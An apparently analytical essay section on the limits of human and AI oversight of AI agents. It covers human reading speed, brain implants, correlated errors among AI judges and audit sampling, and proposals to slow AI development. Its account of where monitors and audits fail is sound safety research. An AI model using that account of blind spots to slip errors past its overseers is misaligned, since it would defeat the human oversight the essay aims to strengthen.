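The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

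Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits count only choices that affect the outcome of a task. When someone types, their choice of key counts, but how hard they press it does not. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit, and a fast typist hitting ten keys a second produces about 10 bits a second.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the limit of 10 bits a second because it seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. The limit would still apply to checkers, whose work is mostly deliberate thought. It may be somewhat higher for language, since speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages.

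The estimate does imply that no display will let people read everything agents write. The Magentic-One log described earlier ran to 7,230 words, or about 43,000 bits at six bits a word. Reading it would take 72 minutes at 10 bits a second and 19 minutes at 39 bits a second. An ordinary reading pace falls between the two, at about half an hour. At that pace, a log a hundred times as long would take about 50 hours.

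People may still be able to judge large pieces of work under this estimate. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, and a few well-chosen facts may be enough to settle it. With a computer-checked proof, for example, a specialist can read the theorem's statement and definitions instead of the proof. Prior knowledge also helps, because a few words can call up a great deal that speaker and listener already share, as Jiang points out. But choosing which facts to show is difficult, and if an agent chooses them, the checker may never see a fact that would change the verdict.

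### Brain implants

Catalini, Hui and Wu include brain-computer interfaces among the tools that might augment checkers. So far these devices have mainly helped people with paralysis or other damage to the nervous system. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that an implant let a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute by decoding her attempts to speak. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy with a similar implant in a man with ALS.

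Jiang expects implants to further improve communication, movement, sensation and treatment, but none of these is an improvement in judgement. More electrodes let a device record more brain activity, and software may decode more from it, but the person still has to form a thought, select it and confirm that it is what they mean to say. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a very advanced implant might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

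Recording verdicts faster would save a checker little time. If a ten-minute review includes one minute of writing down the verdict, an implant that made writing instantaneous would shorten the review by at most 10%. By the formula above, if agents' work doubles every four months, that would let the checker keep pace for less than three more weeks.

An implant that put expertise into the brain would be much more useful. Jiang argues that physical skills such as playing the piano can't be uploaded, because they depend on coordination between a particular brain and body, but leaves open whether factual knowledge could be. Researchers could test whether any such device raised a checker's d′, a measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work.

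### Will people keep an edge?

One view is that people will always have something to add, because they know what they want, can handle unusual cases, and make different mistakes than AI systems do.

The argument is hard to dispute when it concerns values. A family is the authority on which days it wants to visit the aquarium, however capable the agent. But this is mainly a reason to ask people what they want before the work starts. It doesn't show that they can find errors afterwards, and they may misjudge what they want if they don't understand the consequences.

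METR's results suggest that people still have an advantage where success is hard to define, but that advantage may not last. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people's own knowledge adds less as models learn more. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, an aid that helped new raters did little for practised ones. New kinds of unusual cases will keep appearing, but agents may learn to handle them too.

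Independence from AI errors looks more durable, since Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. But independent judgement becomes harder to use as AI improves. Suppose a person and an AI system answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 32 questions, and the AI is wrong on half of those. If the AI's errors fall to 2, they disagree on about 21, and the AI is wrong on fewer than two. Their errors are still unrelated, but someone now has to examine about 13 disagreements, rather than two, to find each AI error.

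### AI checkers and human audits

Another view is that AI systems will do most of the checking while people audit a random sample of what they approve. Sampling has a great advantage here, because the size of the sample depends very little on the total amount of work. If an auditor finds no errors, then at 95% confidence,

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (items audited × auditor's hit rate).

An auditor who never missed an error could examine 300 items, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the error rate was probably below 1%, whether the AI had approved ten thousand items or ten million. An auditor who caught only half of the errors would need to examine 600 items and find nothing wrong to reach the same conclusion.

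An audit measures errors but leaves most of them in place, and a 1% error rate across ten million items means 100,000 errors. It also tends to miss rare disasters. A fault in one item out of 100,000 has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. The AI judges therefore have to catch most serious errors.

Using several AI judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each of two judges misses a share m of faulty items, then

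share that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m).

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges miss exactly the same items. If each judge misses 10% of items, 1% of items get past both when their errors are unrelated, and 4.6% do when φ is 0.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many fully independent judges the panel was worth:

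effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average φ).

On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the 71.8% of its best member. If the judges had the same individual abilities but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

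The panel's agreement was also a weaker sign of accuracy than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People who reviewed only the items on which the judges disagreed would have to read 681 items and would still not see about 29 of the panel's 280 errors.

Kohli's main dataset treats the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But the judges were worth only 2.0 votes on another test, which had definite right answers. The panel also included models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

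Choosing judges from different developers may help somewhat. In Kohli's experiment, models from the same developer shared only slightly more errors than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges for online shopping data, found a larger difference, with a φ of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they still did better than any single judge.

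Shared errors could become a larger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, those three forecasters would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

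Developers can still reduce shared mistakes by making each AI overseer more accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that two overseers wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims when they gave written verdicts. Software that read the models' internal activity reduced this rate to 9.1%. There were fewer errors overall, but those that remained overlapped at least as much as before.

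People are useful auditors partly because they disagree with one another more than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. The comparison favours people because the answers were judged against other people's answers. It also applies to people who judge alone, and auditors who see the AI's verdict first might lose some of that independence.

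### Slowing development

A third response is to slow the development of agents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he set out principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

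The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people understanding or intervening.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland would expect delays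 of about two and four weeks, respectively.

Some critics want to go further and halt AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing a little is no substitute for stopping. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement.

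The opposing view is that slowing down is futile because rivals will carry on. If one country slows down and another does not, the same agents may arrive only slightly later, from developers who take fewer precautions. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports President Trump's related warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

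Amodei accepts part of this argument, calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and therefore an international deal. So the futility argument is stronger against a long slowdown by one country than against a wait of 60 to 90 days.

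A waiting period would give ordinary checkers limited help. It would restrict the use of a new model in AI research, but companies could still sell the current agents to more customers, so the amount of work to check could keep growing. If that work doubles every four months, delaying its growth by two months would have the same effect as raising verification capacity by 41%. Two months is long enough to test checkers with planted errors from a new model and revise a lesson on its faults, but far too short to train an expert.

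Engels and colleagues offer a formula that helps to show what the extra time has to achieve. If oversight of each new generation of AI has the same independent chance of failing, p, then

chance of no failure so far = (1 − p)^(number of generations).

If p is 10%, a failure becomes more likely than not by the seventh generation. Longer waits would delay the seventh generation without changing those odds. If developers used the waits to cut p to 5%, a failure would not become more likely than not until the fourteenth generation.
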